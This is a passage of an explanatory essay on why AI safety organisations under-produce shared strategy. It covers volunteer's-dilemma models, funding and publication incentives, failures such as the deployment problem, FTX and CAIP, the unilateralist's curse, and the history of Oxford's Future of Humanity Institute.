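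Because the organisations are identical and cannot coordinate, the natural solution is one in which each of them abstains with the same probability, q. An organisation that writes the plan gets b − c for certain. An organisation that abstains gets b unless all N − 1 others abstain as well, which happens with probability q^(N−1), so its expected payoff is b(1 − q^(N−1)). It will leave its choice to chance only if these two payoffs are equal:

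b − c = b(1 − q^(N−1)), which simplifies to q^(N−1) = c/b.

Suppose there are ten organisations and writing the plan costs a fifth of what it is worth to each of them, so c/b is 0.2. Then q is the ninth root of 0.2, or about 0.84, and the chance that all ten abstain is q to the tenth power, or about 17%. The table gives the results for this case and two other group sizes, with percentages rounded so that each row adds up to 100%.

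| Organisations | Chance that each abstains | Nobody acts | Exactly one acts | Two or more act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 4% | 32% | 64% |
| 10 | 0.84 | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.98 | 20% | 32% | 48% |

With ten organisations, exactly one writes the plan in only a third of cases. In the rest, either nobody writes it or several organisations duplicate the work. As Diekmann noted, payoffs in this equilibrium are very low. Each organisation gets b − c on average, the same as if it wrote the plan every time.

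Going from two organisations to ten makes it four times as likely that nobody acts, but going from ten to a hundred raises the chance by only three percentage points, and it never exceeds c/b. In a field as large as AI safety, making plans easier to produce or more useful would therefore reduce that chance more than cutting the number of organisations would.

#### Shared goals and agreed assignments

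The problem remains even if all ten organisations care only about reducing existential risk. In that case, b is the value of the plan to their common goal, and each organisation counts everyone's costs as its own. The other organisations' expected costs are the same whether it writes the plan or abstains, so they cancel out of the comparison and the condition is again q^(N−1) = c/b.

Altruism does change the size of b. If organisations are perfectly altruistic and count the whole benefit instead of only their own tenth, c/b falls from 0.2 to 0.02. The chance that nobody writes the plan, which was substantial when they counted only their own gains, drops to about 1%. But the chance that two or more organisations write it rises to 92%, and on average between three and four do.

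An agreed assignment prevents both outcomes. If the ten organisations agree that one of them will write the plan, that organisation has no reason to back out, because it knows nobody else will write the plan and having it is worth the work. The other nine have no reason to write a second one. *Co-ordination and leadership in the unregulated common property*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), gives a two-player example in which a coin toss decides who acts. Each player's expected payoff is then 8, compared with 7.33 if they choose independently. When they choose independently, there is also a one in nine chance that neither acts, which is the worst outcome.

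Nobody has to enforce such an agreement, so in principle a mandate could work even if the organisation holding it had no power over the others. But the agreement is hard to reach, because all ten organisations would prefer somebody else to take the job, and they would need a meeting or a trusted convener to settle who does it.

### How people behave in experiments

*An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) tested the game in a laboratory with groups of various sizes. As the theory predicts, individuals volunteered less often in larger groups. But larger groups were more likely to have at least one volunteer, which is the opposite of the prediction. The researchers could explain this by allowing for some randomness in people's choices, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who volunteers when the theory predicts they won't.

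Some people also like to be the one who helps. In *Let Me, or Let George?* (2017), Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo gave $10 to all but one member of each group. Anyone with money could volunteer to give up $1 or $4, depending on the session, and the member without money would then receive as much as the volunteer had left. Only the first volunteer had to pay. The researchers reasoned that people who volunteered at the first possible moment wanted to do the good deed personally, and called them "let-me-do-it" types.

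When helping cost $1, they estimated that 22% of people were of this type if the donor stayed anonymous, and 36% if the donor's name would be announced to the room. When it cost $4, the figures were 15% and 19%. At that price, about 40% of people refused to help even when nobody else could.

These results are somewhat encouraging for strategy. A field of a thousand people probably contains many who would enjoy writing its plan. Public credit seems to attract more of them, though it had less effect when helping required a large sacrifice, and writing a serious plan takes months. Bergstrom and colleagues concluded that enthusiasts can overcome the free-rider problem unless a task needs widespread participation. One enthusiast can write a plan, but it won't have much effect until many organisations change what they do.

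Diekmann's game also differs from real strategy work because its players all choose at once, whereas an organisation can usually check whether a plan exists before starting another. In an interview with the American Economic Association about a later paper, Bergstrom said that a stranded traveller might get help sooner on a city street than on a lonely country road, depending on the situation. Passers-by arrive one after another and can see whether the traveller still needs help.

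In the game, one volunteer produces the full benefit and a second adds nothing, but a second plan for AI safety might expose a mistake in the first. A bad plan could even do harm, particularly if the organisation that wrote it acts on it alone, a danger related to what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Real organisations also differ greatly in what they would gain. The model is useful for showing that good intentions cannot replace an agreement about who does what, but its percentages are not forecasts for any real field.

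### Grants, jobs and publication

Several everyday incentives may raise the cost of strategy work or lower the reward. The evidence for them varies a lot.

#### Grants and the cost of criticism

A nonprofit whose grant pays for specified results has little time for other work, and one with a single year of funding has little reason to plan five years ahead for its whole field. Both arguments are plausible but untested. No public dataset seems to record how long existential-risk grants last or how many of them specify deliverables. Gooen's reluctance to recommend plans of three years or longer is relevant, but it is one person's judgement.

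There are few funders. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes nonprofits and training programmes that depend on a small, close-knit group of donors with ties to EA. A reader commenting on Transformer's site described researchers who struggle to match their own vision to one that a funder will support. The reader advised against relying on a single source of income, but acknowledged that having several takes more time and effort.

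Concentrated funding could discourage strategy in particular, because a useful plan has to identify work that deserves less money. Whoever writes it may be criticising a future employer or the funder of their next grant. Many people at AI companies, nonprofits and grantmakers are also friends or former colleagues. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled these ties in good faith, but the ties still look like conflicts of interest.

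There is no good evidence that funders punish critics, and some people do criticise openly. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Transformer published an article on insularity although Coefficient Giving is its primary funder. But Hendrycks runs an established organisation, and a junior researcher with a one-year grant might be more cautious.

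#### Academic credit and slow feedback

University researchers need to publish papers, and many strategic questions do not make good ones. Siebe Rozendal, who co-wrote Convergence Analysis's 2019 article, told a commenter that much strategy research remained to be done, perhaps especially on questions unattractive to academic journals. His example was the question of which actions and institutions the world needs in order to reduce existential risk. A good answer might be a ranked list that involves many judgement calls and no new method, and it could be out of date before peer review was complete.

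This is less of an obstacle outside universities, where many people have stopped relying on academic publication. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Many researchers post their work on preprint servers or on LessWrong. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, said that somebody who expects human-level AI within two years might feel they have no time to write. The same impatience could discourage people from working on strategy, since a plan takes time to write and helps only if others then have time to act on it.

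Strategists also struggle to find out whether they were right. Rozendal pointed out that companies can judge their strategy by profit, while existential-risk organisations have no measure as clear. If no catastrophe happens in the next ten years, the plan may have worked, or the risk may have been low all along. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, quotes an expert on this work in its guide to AI strategy careers. The expert warned that it is difficult to produce strategy research that is probably right, persuades other people and is deep enough to guide their actions, and thought many people could do more good in other kinds of work. The guide is more optimistic in noting that few people have tried, so the easier discoveries may still be available.

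#### Jobs

A researcher who accepts all this may still not find a job. In its 2026 career review, 80,000 Hours says that very few organisations do dedicated macrostrategy research, that their teams tend to be very small, and that readers might struggle to get hired. It estimates that probably only dozens of people do such research on AI. With so few posts, learning machine learning or policy is less risky for a young researcher, because many more employers could use those skills.

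Some routes into strategy work are opening. MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, offers a stream on AI macrostrategy run by Forethought, a small research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. Competition for places is strong, since applications to MATS as a whole have grown about twentyfold in three years. The stream's topics include the speed of AI progress, the concentration of power and the governance of space. These are important strategic questions, but a fellow could spend months on any of them without asking how AI safety organisations should divide work among themselves.

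### Strategy in private documents

Some strategy work may exist without outsiders knowing about it. In 2019 Wei Dai, an independent researcher, wrote in a comment on Convergence Analysis's article that he had recently heard of a "fair bit" of private research and discussion on AI strategy, policy and governance, for instance in Google documents among people at FHI and OpenAI. Dai had no access to these discussions and, based on the article's acknowledgements, thought its authors didn't either.

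Dai considered whether outsiders should try to join the private discussions, press for them to become more public, or start a separate public effort. He leaned towards the last if there were enough people and the risks were manageable, because different ways of working produce different blind spots. He pointed out that Bitcoin had come from an informal online forum. One of the article's authors agreed and confirmed that they were not well connected to the private discussions.

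#### Reasons for secrecy

The strongest reason to keep strategy private is that publishing it might do harm. An information hazard is true information that could help someone cause damage, such as a list of the easiest ways to make a pandemic worse. Even a vague warning can draw attention to a danger. One participant in the 2019 discussion thought strategy research was especially likely to do this and was puzzled that anyone wanted more of it published. Convergence's researchers replied that a network for sharing drafts could handle the sensitive parts. Other commenters mentioned Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book on advanced AI, as a sign that people could discuss much of the subject openly.

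Convenience probably explains much of the rest. Dai had posted several strategic arguments on LessWrong and received little response from people who worked on strategy professionally. One of the article's authors suggested that researchers at FHI or OpenAI could get quick feedback from colleagues nearby, so they had no incentive to seek it from strangers. The machine-learning professor David Krueger reported in 2023 that AI safety researchers outside universities typically gave him three reasons for not publishing in mainstream venues, one of which was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

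#### Publishing habits in 2025 and 2026

People in the field still routinely share work in private documents. In a 2026 description of how it works, Forethought says it mostly publishes reports on its website, but that some work may end up in privately shared documents. This policy is fairly open, but outsiders can't tell how much work stays private.

According to Transformer, OpenAI and DeepMind began around 2022 to tighten control over what staff could publish, as they turned more of their research into products. A former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously for fear of professional retaliation, described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers and blog posts. The employee said researchers avoided projects they did not expect the company to clear for publication. This is one person's account and concerns research in general, but strategy that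 discusses rivals or regulation is likely to need at least as much clearance.

Personal contacts also save time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, told Transformer that he could message people he knew, whereas he had to vet strangers who applied to his team. LessWrong is open to anyone, but its offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, requires authors to earn the trust of existing members, and its moderators do not consider a job in AI alignment enough.

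#### Costs for outsiders

Dai later saw a sample of the private documents, which he considered small but probably fairly representative. They all seemed to be based on the assumption that a reasonable amount of spending on technical safety would make advanced AI both safe and competitive, so the main problem would be to stop developers from neglecting safety to get ahead. Meanwhile, technical researchers were discussing the possibility that no feasible amount of spending would be enough. Each group was relying on an assumption that the other might have corrected. This suggests that secrecy harms insiders too, though Dai's reading is hard to check because the documents are still private.

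Secrecy also stops organisations from escaping Diekmann's dilemma by checking whether anybody has already volunteered. Some outsiders will repeat work already done in private, and others will assume that a large organisation has done it and leave it alone. One commenter in 2019 saw few signs that private strategists were getting exceptional results, and concluded that the work was either not being done or failing, though an outsider cannot easily tell which.

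### Large funders and AI companies

Olson's analysis also suggests an objection to the whole argument. A group member that gains enough from a shared good will pay for it alone, and AI safety has a funder roughly large enough to do this. Coefficient Giving supplied about 62% of the 2025 funding in Manifund's digest. If it receives a similar share of the benefit from a better strategy, it should be willing to pay for any plan whose value to the whole field is more than about 1.6 times its cost. So a field with a dominant funder should have at least some strategy, and the research team that Carlsmith joined at Open Philanthropy shows that the funder has paid for some.

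The objection shows that the public-good argument cannot explain a complete absence of strategy, but there are still reasons to expect too little of it, or the wrong kind. Coefficient Giving would stop paying for strategy work once more of it no longer improved its own grants enough to justify the expense. It mainly needs to know what to fund, and it can decide this in internal documents, which would help the rest of the field only through the resulting grants. Its share of funding is at best a rough guide to its share of the benefit, because governments and AI companies could also benefit from a good plan.

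AI companies have even more money and strong reasons to plan their own safety work. After an accident, a company could lose customers and face lawsuits and stricter regulation. But a company's interests can differ from the world's. A plan for the whole field might recommend slower development, tighter rules or more money for the company's critics, and a company that paid for such a plan could decide not to publish it. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a "much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for discussion of its downsides.

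## What goes wrong when nobody does it

A field with no shared strategy can go wrong in at least four ways. An important task may go undone because every organisation leaves it to the others, as in the volunteer's dilemma. Several organisations may do the same work when one would have been enough. Most of them may rely on the same approach, which leaves the field with few alternatives if that approach is wrong. One organisation may take a step that most others consider harmful, because nothing obliges it to consult them first.

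All four can also happen in a field with plenty of strategy. A task may go undone because it is too hard or too expensive, and organisations may agree on an approach because the evidence favours it. Lack of strategy is to blame only if someone with a view of the whole field and enough standing to be heard would probably have changed the outcome.

### Tasks that nobody takes

#### The deployment problem

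In February 2022 Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy published *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*. It listed questions whose answers he thought would let funders spend far more money well. One was the "AI deployment problem" of how and when to build and deploy powerful AI while nobody is sure how safe it is or how close other developers are to deploying their own.

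Karnofsky gave the example of a company that is at least 95% confident it could build a "virtual scientist" in three months by scaling up one of its systems. The company would need at least another year to be confident of making it behave as intended, and it has no idea whether its rivals are equally close. It could build the system and hope for the best, or wait and risk a less careful company building one first. It could also approach its rivals or its government, but it would have to decide what to show them and what to ask for.

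He estimated that fewer than 20 people worked full-time on questions like those on his list, counting every organisation with more than one member. On the deployment problem, he knew of no plausible general proposal for what a company close to transformative AI should do. At most a handful of people were trying to write one within a year.

Karnofsky offered a partial answer that December in *Racing through a minefield* (2022), which compared AI developers to racers crossing a minefield where a single mine could endanger all of them. Careful developers have to stay ahead of careless ones without setting off a mine themselves. He wanted careful developers to demonstrate the dangers of AI systems to others, make deals that reduce the pressure to race, and share safety methods while protecting information that would help careless rivals. He also hoped for global monitoring to find and stop dangerous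 projects. He did not expect commercial incentives to produce most of this.

Inventing a good safety method would solve only part of the problem, because somebody would still have to make sure every developer used it. Karnofsky thought the situation would be nerve-wracking even if a safe system took only about 10% more effort to build than a dangerous one, since so many developers might skip the extra work. In a more detailed version of the argument, he gave the job of checking on developers to an imaginary organisation called IAIA, which could be anything from a private nonprofit to an international agency backed by a treaty. He acknowledged that it was unlike any existing organisation.

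Others have since filled some of the gap. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which gives regulators part of IAIA's job within one market. In mid-2025, the United States had no federal law requiring developers to guard against existential risks. Research has grown more slowly. After more than 25 one-to-one meetings in early 2024, mostly with senior managers and researchers working on catastrophic risks, one person reported that very little work was going into the deployment problem. The 80,000 Hours estimate of dozens of AI macrostrategy researchers in 2026 suggests modest growth from Karnofsky's figure, though the two counts use different definitions.

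Karnofsky suggested that difficulty was part of the explanation. He called most of the questions on his list extremely hard to investigate productively, and thought the vast majority of people were not suited to them. He advised anyone interested to start by picturing a free day spent on one of the questions, and to give up if they could not imagine what they would do with it. He expected most people to drop out before they got to spending four weeks on a question.

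Two researchers who did attempt the work reached very different answers. *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed*, by Eli Lifland and Charlotte Siegmann, extended Karnofsky's scenario of a careful company about to develop transformative AI. Lifland put the company's chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 25%, and Siegmann put it at 56%. Lifland estimated that doubling or halving the effort to reduce the risk would change it by 3% of its existing level, while Siegmann estimated 0.4%, so a planner who consulted both would still not know how much the extra effort was worth.

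With money and a clear assignment, people might have produced more proposals in 2022, so the shortage of research looks partly like a failure of strategy. The lack of an enforcer has more to do with power, because nobody in AI safety could have created an agency able to shut down a careless company, however good their plan.

#### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund launched in early 2022 and quickly became one of the largest donors to existential-risk work. Its money came mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX went bankrupt that November, and many organisations lost money they had been counting on. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

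Gooen gave vetting the Future Fund as an example of a job that nobody had. He originally assumed that EA's leaders had done it, but later learned that Open Philanthropy had deliberately kept its distance, partly because it saw the fund as a competitor and did not consider vetting it its responsibility. CEA was poorly placed to do the job because it had received funding from FTX and Bankman-Fried had once sat on its board.

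*Time* magazine reported in 2023 that former colleagues of Bankman-Fried had warned several EA leaders about his conduct in 2018 and 2019, after a dispute at his trading firm. These warnings did not reveal the later fraud, and a law firm hired by Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed CEA, found no evidence that anyone there had known about the fraud. But someone whose job was to vet large donors would have had a reason to collect the warnings and consider what they meant for grantees.

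That person would probably still have missed the fraud. The venture capital firm Sequoia had a strong financial reason to check FTX carefully, yet it invested more than $200 million and lost all of it. It would have been easier to judge how much the field should depend on the fortune of one young company in a volatile industry. Even a planner who believed FTX was honest could have advised organisations to delay long-term commitments. The lack of such a planner may therefore have increased the damage, but it did not cause the fraud or make it much harder to detect.

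### Duplicated work

Duplication is the hardest of these failures to document, because organisations rarely announce that their work was redundant. Two studies of the same question may also be worth having, since the second team might find a mistake in the first team's work or reach readers who would never have seen it.

General surveys of AI risk illustrate the difficulty. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* spends most of its 55 pages on how AI could cause harm and about six on what to do about it. RAND's 73-page *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, biological weapons or geoengineering, and mostly recommends further research. The two overlap in subject, but RAND was writing for national security researchers and tried to work out whether extinction was possible at all, so a central planner might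 well have approved both.

People also try to solve problems that professionals elsewhere have already worked on. At a conference in 2025, participants spent an hour discussing how to estimate the value of donations to AI safety. They considered counting citations, for instance, and wondered how to weigh a mention in an academic paper against one in the press. One participant was outraged, because established foundations have used written scoring systems for years. He had also been unable to find out whether the large AI safety funders had any measures, or what they were. Better communication would have helped, but the foundations' measures are better suited to programmes with visible results, such as housing for homeless people, than to attempts to prevent a catastrophe.

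Organisations can also avoid duplication without a planner. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group in Washington, chose to focus on mandatory safety rules because two other organisations were already focusing on more moderate bills. CAIP endorsed about a dozen moderate bills but left most of the work on them to the others. It could do this because everyone's priorities were public. A shared list of who is working on what might therefore prevent much of the duplication that does occur, with far less effort than a strategy for the field would take.

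### Many organisations making the same bet

In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, CAIP's director, warned in *Please Donate to CAIP (Post 1 of 7 on AI Governance)* that CAIP would have to close unless it found new funding within 30 days. In the rest of the series he argued that the AI governance field spent too much on academic research and too little on persuading politicians. He had an obvious interest in this conclusion, since more money for advocacy might have saved his organisation. CAIP had ceased operations by the time the last post appeared.

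#### Three or four researchers for every advocate

Green-Lowe counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates in American AI governance, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He worked from organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles and classified people mainly by job title. He split managers and support staff between the two groups according to what their organisations did. He left out government employees, most professors, technical researchers and people who worked on recruitment or fundraising.

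He did not publish the list of names, because some organisations prefer a low profile, but he offered to show it to people with a good reason to see it. Nobody else seems to have repeated the count. Even so, only a very large error would reverse the result. The two groups would be equal only if about 73 of the people he classed as researchers were really advocates. He also left out CAIP's own ten staff, but counting them all as advocates would lower the ratio only to about 3.1.

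Some researchers also talk to politicians. Green-Lowe allowed for this by assuming that every researcher spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and was half as effective per hour as professional advocates. That changed the totals to roughly 180 researchers and 65 advocates.

#### Why the ratio might matter

Green-Lowe ranked work in AI governance by how many steps separate it from changing the incentives of AI developers.

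| Steps away | Kind of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Government | Passing a law that penalises reckless developers |
| 1 | Advocacy | Asking a state attorney general to block a company's restructuring |
| 2 | Drafting | Writing a model bill |
| 3 | Commentary | Arguing about which models a rule should cover |
| 4 | Theory | Listing the risks and benefits of open models |

Work several steps away from its goal helps only if other people complete the steps in between. Researchers have been compared to surveyors on a building site. One surveyor is worth having on a crew of 1,000, but a crew of two would build more houses if both picked up hammers.

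In a simple model of this argument, a field with A advocates and R researchers achieves A(1 + kR), where k is the fraction by which each researcher makes every advocate more effective. For a fixed total number of people, this is greatest when A − R = 1/k, so advocates should outnumber researchers however useful research is. If k is 1%, an arbitrary figure, the best way to divide the 258 people Green-Lowe counted is about 179 advocates and 79 researchers. They would achieve 1.9 times as much as they do in their existing jobs.

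The formula works only if research has no value except through these particular advocates. But civil servants, AI companies and foreign governments may also use the research, and advocates hired five years later can use the same paper at no extra cost. Someone also has to work out which laws would help. One reader who agreed with much of the argument still thought research was very important because the field did not yet have good enough answers.

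Green-Lowe replied to this kind of objection by counting about a dozen good existing policy proposals that nobody had drafted as legislation or taken to Congress. He also described how little many congressional offices knew. In December 2024 at least five of them were very surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers, and in April 2025 a district office director asked him for material explaining what a data centre was. These are one lobbyist's anecdotes, but explaining such basic facts would require no further research. In the 2024 meetings with senior people, many named communication as the biggest problem facing AI safety, which gives his argument some independent support.

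#### Funders who watched one another

Green-Lowe blamed the imbalance on grantmakers. He estimated that their AI safety teams had four people with an academic style of thinking for every political advocate, and he found almost nobody who had made grants outside EA. He also complained that the funders had no written scoring criteria. In his previous job he had helped run grant competitions for homelessness services, in which applicants earned points for specified results and could see why others had won. He sent a draft of his criticisms to the five largest institutional donors before publishing. Some corrected details, but he did not think the corrections affected his main point.

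There are other explanations for CAIP's failure to raise money. One of SFF's recommenders told CAIP that there wasn't room to fund every excellent American policy group that had applied. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, another account of the closure, gives reasons that include both hiring mistakes at CAIP and an unreasonably high bar for advocacy projects. A manager at another fund defended the lack of numerical criteria. He had once favoured estimating how much each grant would reduce the risk of catastrophe, but came to think accurate estimates were so difficult that funders mostly had to rely on their judgement.

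The funders' refusals may also have been less independent than they looked. In a later comment, Green-Lowe said that one of CAIP's early leaders had lost interest, mostly for private reasons, and that funders had given this far too much weight. Another SFF recommender admitted mainly deferring to people in Washington. One reader, who felt unqualified to judge an advocacy group from outside, reasoned that CAIP's case was probably weaker than it appeared because the funders could see it and still weren't funding the group. If several donors think this way, one early doubt can become a consensus without anyone examining the organisation closely.

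A strategy for the whole field would not necessarily correct this, and might make it worse if every funder adopted the same mistaken plan. More independent judgement would be a better remedy. The person who held the 2024 meetings suggested that $1 billion in a foundation independent of Open Philanthropy could be worth several times as much as another $1 billion in Open Philanthropy. A sceptical reader objected that this would require Open Philanthropy to be allocating its grants very inefficiently. The reply was that if the community had $20 billion to give away, a new perspective would need to improve future decisions by only 10% to be worth $2 billion. Green-Lowe suggested that medium-sized donors pay an analyst about $50,000 to run a separate three-month grant round, deliberately duplicating the large funders' work to find their mistakes.

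#### Disagreement about goals

A field may also spread its money badly because its members disagree about what to achieve. Karnofsky wrote in 2022 that funders might productively spend billions on a medium-term outcome, such as delaying transformative AI by five years, if they were confident that the outcome was good, but they lacked that confidence.

To learn more about these disagreements, Michael Aird and Max Räuker of Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, sent a survey in late 2022 to 229 people they considered knowledgeable about AI governance, and 107 replied. The survey asked how respondents would feel about funding each of 53 intermediate goals, meaning outcomes that might make the arrival of advanced AI go better. It also asked for their "theory of victory", an account of what success would look like and how humanity might get there. Aird and Räuker published the results in 2023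 and described limited strategic clarity as a key bottleneck for the field.

The survey is now mainly of historical interest because AI and AI policy have changed so much. It also sampled people already known to the field, so it could measure how much insiders agreed but not whether they shared a mistake. A funder could use such ratings to find goals with broad support, but would still have to decide how much to spend on each and find organisations to pursue them.

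#### The balance between fields

When organisations make similar bets, a whole field can end up short of money. In early 2024, the person who had held the meetings guessed that at least 60% of EA's resources for catastrophic risks went to AI or closely related issues. Nuclear security received almost nothing from EA and perhaps $30 million a year from all philanthropists.

A reader asked why Open Philanthropy did not double that figure, since it could easily afford to. The interviewer, who did not speak for Open Philanthropy, replied that AI and engineered pandemics might still be more urgent, and that grants in a new area would take up staff time that could go towards larger grants elsewhere. These are sensible reasons for one funder to stay out, but other donors could reason the same way, and nobody was responsible for asking whether total funding for nuclear security was too low.

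### One actor taking a harmful step

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the unilateralist's curse, a danger that arises even when everybody means well. It applies when each member of a group can alone take an action that affects everyone, and the members judge the action's value separately. Publishing dangerous research is an example, because a single publication is enough to release it.

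In this model, each actor estimates the step's true value with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The outcome therefore depends on whoever has the most optimistic estimate. Suppose 20 actors consider a harmful step, and each has a 5% chance of mistakenly judging it to be good. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). With 100 actors, it is more than 99%.

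#### Three remedies

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg proposed three kinds of remedy. The actors can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, which should reduce their errors. If they cannot talk, an actor who wants to act when others do not can correct for the likelihood of being the most optimistic member of the group. Or they can defer, for example by accepting a majority vote or the decision of an agreed authority. The philosophers' general advice, which they called a principle of conformity, is to be less willing to act alone in these situations.

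Deference can also prevent useful action. The next table shows the chance that somebody takes the harmful step under different rules, and the chance that somebody takes a valuable but unpopular one. Each of the 20 actors has only a 10% chance of recognising the valuable step as good.

| Rule | Harmful step | Valuable but unpopular step |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act | 64% | 88% |
| Two actors must be in favour | 26% | 61% |
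| Three actors must be in favour | 8% | 32% |

Requiring three supporters prevents most of the harm, but it also prevents the valuable step about two-thirds of the time. Bostrom and his colleagues acknowledged that dissidents and mavericks had often brought about progress that most of their contemporaries would have opposed, so it was unclear whether universal conformity would have improved history. The right rule depends on how bad a mistake would be, so releasing a pathogen may call for far more than three supporters and starting a newsletter for fewer.

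#### Horsepox and other cases

In a well-known biosecurity case, a Canadian team built the horsepox virus from pieces of DNA ordered by mail and published the work in *PLOS ONE* in 2018. Horsepox is related to smallpox, which killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it. The researchers hoped their work would lead to a safer vaccine, but several specialists thought they should not have done it, because the method could help someone recreate smallpox.

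The case fits the model. Any capable laboratory could have done the work and any willing journal could have published it, so one favourable judgement at each stage was enough. Other journals had rejected the paper, although they may have had reasons unrelated to security. A committee at *PLOS ONE* considered the risks and concluded that the benefits outweighed them. So the paper was not simply the work of one reckless person, and it is uncertain whether most experts would have voted against it. An agreed process for deciding such cases before the experiment began would have helped more than a general biosecurity strategy.

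Careless deployment of AI looks similar in that one developer could endanger everyone, but the developers in Karnofsky's minefield also want to win. A company that expects large profits may go ahead even if it agrees with its rivals about how dangerous deployment is, and reminding it to be modest about its own judgement would not remove that incentive.

Advocacy shows the opposite risk. Clumsy lobbying can put officials off, so other organisations and funders have a reason to be wary of newcomers. The reader who deferred to CAIP's funders worried about this kind of damage, such as the group offending people or taking attention from better organisations. Such caution works like the rule requiring three supporters, and may have protected the field from a bad lobbying campaign. If Green-Lowe was right about Congress, it also deprived the field of some of the few people explaining the risks there.

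## Institutes that studied strategy for existential risk

Since 2005, several institutes have studied questions that an organisation working on a single risk has little reason to ask, such as which risks matter most and what everyone might have overlooked. The two best-known, both at Oxford, have closed.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005 with three years of funding from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who had just made what was then the largest donation in Oxford's history. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, FHI's staff liked to say that the university had seated Bostrom and Martin next to each other at a dinner for donors. On its first website, FHI said it aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects".

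At first FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Sandberg, who was one of them, recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that they sometimes took on less relevant research to pay the bills. An EU grant paid for work on the ethics of human enhancement. Later the reinsurance company Amlin paid FHI to study whether insurers were creating a new danger by all relying on the same imperfect models of catastrophes.

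Between 2005 and 2016, FHI received £4 million to £4.5 million, about 60% of it from the Oxford Martin School and about 20% each from Amlin and private donors. Open Philanthropy then granted £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, with few restrictions on how FHI could use the money. Just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff, plus interns and visitors.

#### Macrostrategy

Bostrom saw macrostrategy as the study of how present actions might affect humanity's distant future. Much of this work at FHI was a search for "crucial considerations", the institute's term for facts or arguments that could overturn a priority. Sandberg compares finding one to realising that you have been holding the map upside down.

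Bostrom's 2003 paper on "astronomical waste", for example, argues that anyone who accepts the utilitarian view that total wellbeing is what matters should care much more about preventing extinction than about developing technology quickly. The reachable universe could support an enormous number of lives, so each year of delay in settling it could lose a great deal of wellbeing, which is a reason for speed. But extinction would lose the whole future, while a delay loses only a small part of it. If the future could last a billion years and its value is spread evenly over that time, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth as much as avoiding a delay of 10 million years.

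Sandberg also gives a rule for how much effort to put into choosing between projects. Someone who picks between two projects at random will on average get a result halfway between them, so finding out which is better is worth up to half the difference. If one project would do $10 million worth of good and the other $2 million, it is worth spending up to $4 million to identify the better one. FHI's researchers thought differences of this size were common, which would make strategy research worthwhile whenever it can identify the better project.

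FHI applied this reasoning to its own work. By 2010 its researchers had concluded that human enhancement would probably matter much less over the following years than catastrophic risks or AI, and FHI largely stopped studying it. Bostrom started a book on existential risk in 2009, but the chapter on AI kept growing and eventually became *Superintelligence*. FHI hired two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Its staff later came to think that a technical solution might not be enough. In 2017 Allan Dafoe joined to set up a programme on AI governance, which became FHI's largest team.

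Sandberg described the general approach as finding a neglected topic, showing that people could make progress on it, attracting researchers and then handing it over. The governance team left Oxford in 2021 to escape the university's bureaucracy and became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

#### Which ideas FHI started

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) says on its *Macrostrategy Research Group* page that many of the field's core concepts and techniques came from its scholars. Sandberg, a member of FHI's staff, lists existential risk, astronomical waste, information hazards, the unilateralist's curse and differential technological development (developing protective technologies before dangerous ones) among the concepts he says originated there.

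The list gives FHI too much credit in places. By Sandberg's own account, Bostrom introduced existential risk and differential technological development in a 2002 paper and astronomical waste in 2003, before FHI existed. In its closing statement, quoted in Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*, the institute claimed only that it was "involved in the germination" of its ideas. Sandberg also acknowledges that on many topics, people outside FHI did most of the field-building, and FHI gave them a place to visit and discuss it.

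#### Why it closed

In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI, stopped the institute from hiring or raising money. A large part of the 2018 grant went unspent. Senior researchers and most of the junior ones left. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

The faculty has never published its reasons for the freeze. The university told Ough that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close FHI after doing so. Bostrom said the university told him it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI. He also asked whether the decision was related to an offensive email about race that he wrote in 1996 and that became public in January 2023, and he said the university told him it was not. The university had suspended him while it investigated the email, and concluded that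 he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere.

FHI and the faculty had been on bad terms for years. FHI's staff wanted to hire quickly and work with companies and nonprofits, and they found the university's procedures maddening. One administrator invented a unit of effort called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get access to one small grant that the funder and the university had already approved. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, thought the faculty wanted papers in prestigious journals, while FHI wanted ideas that could improve the world.

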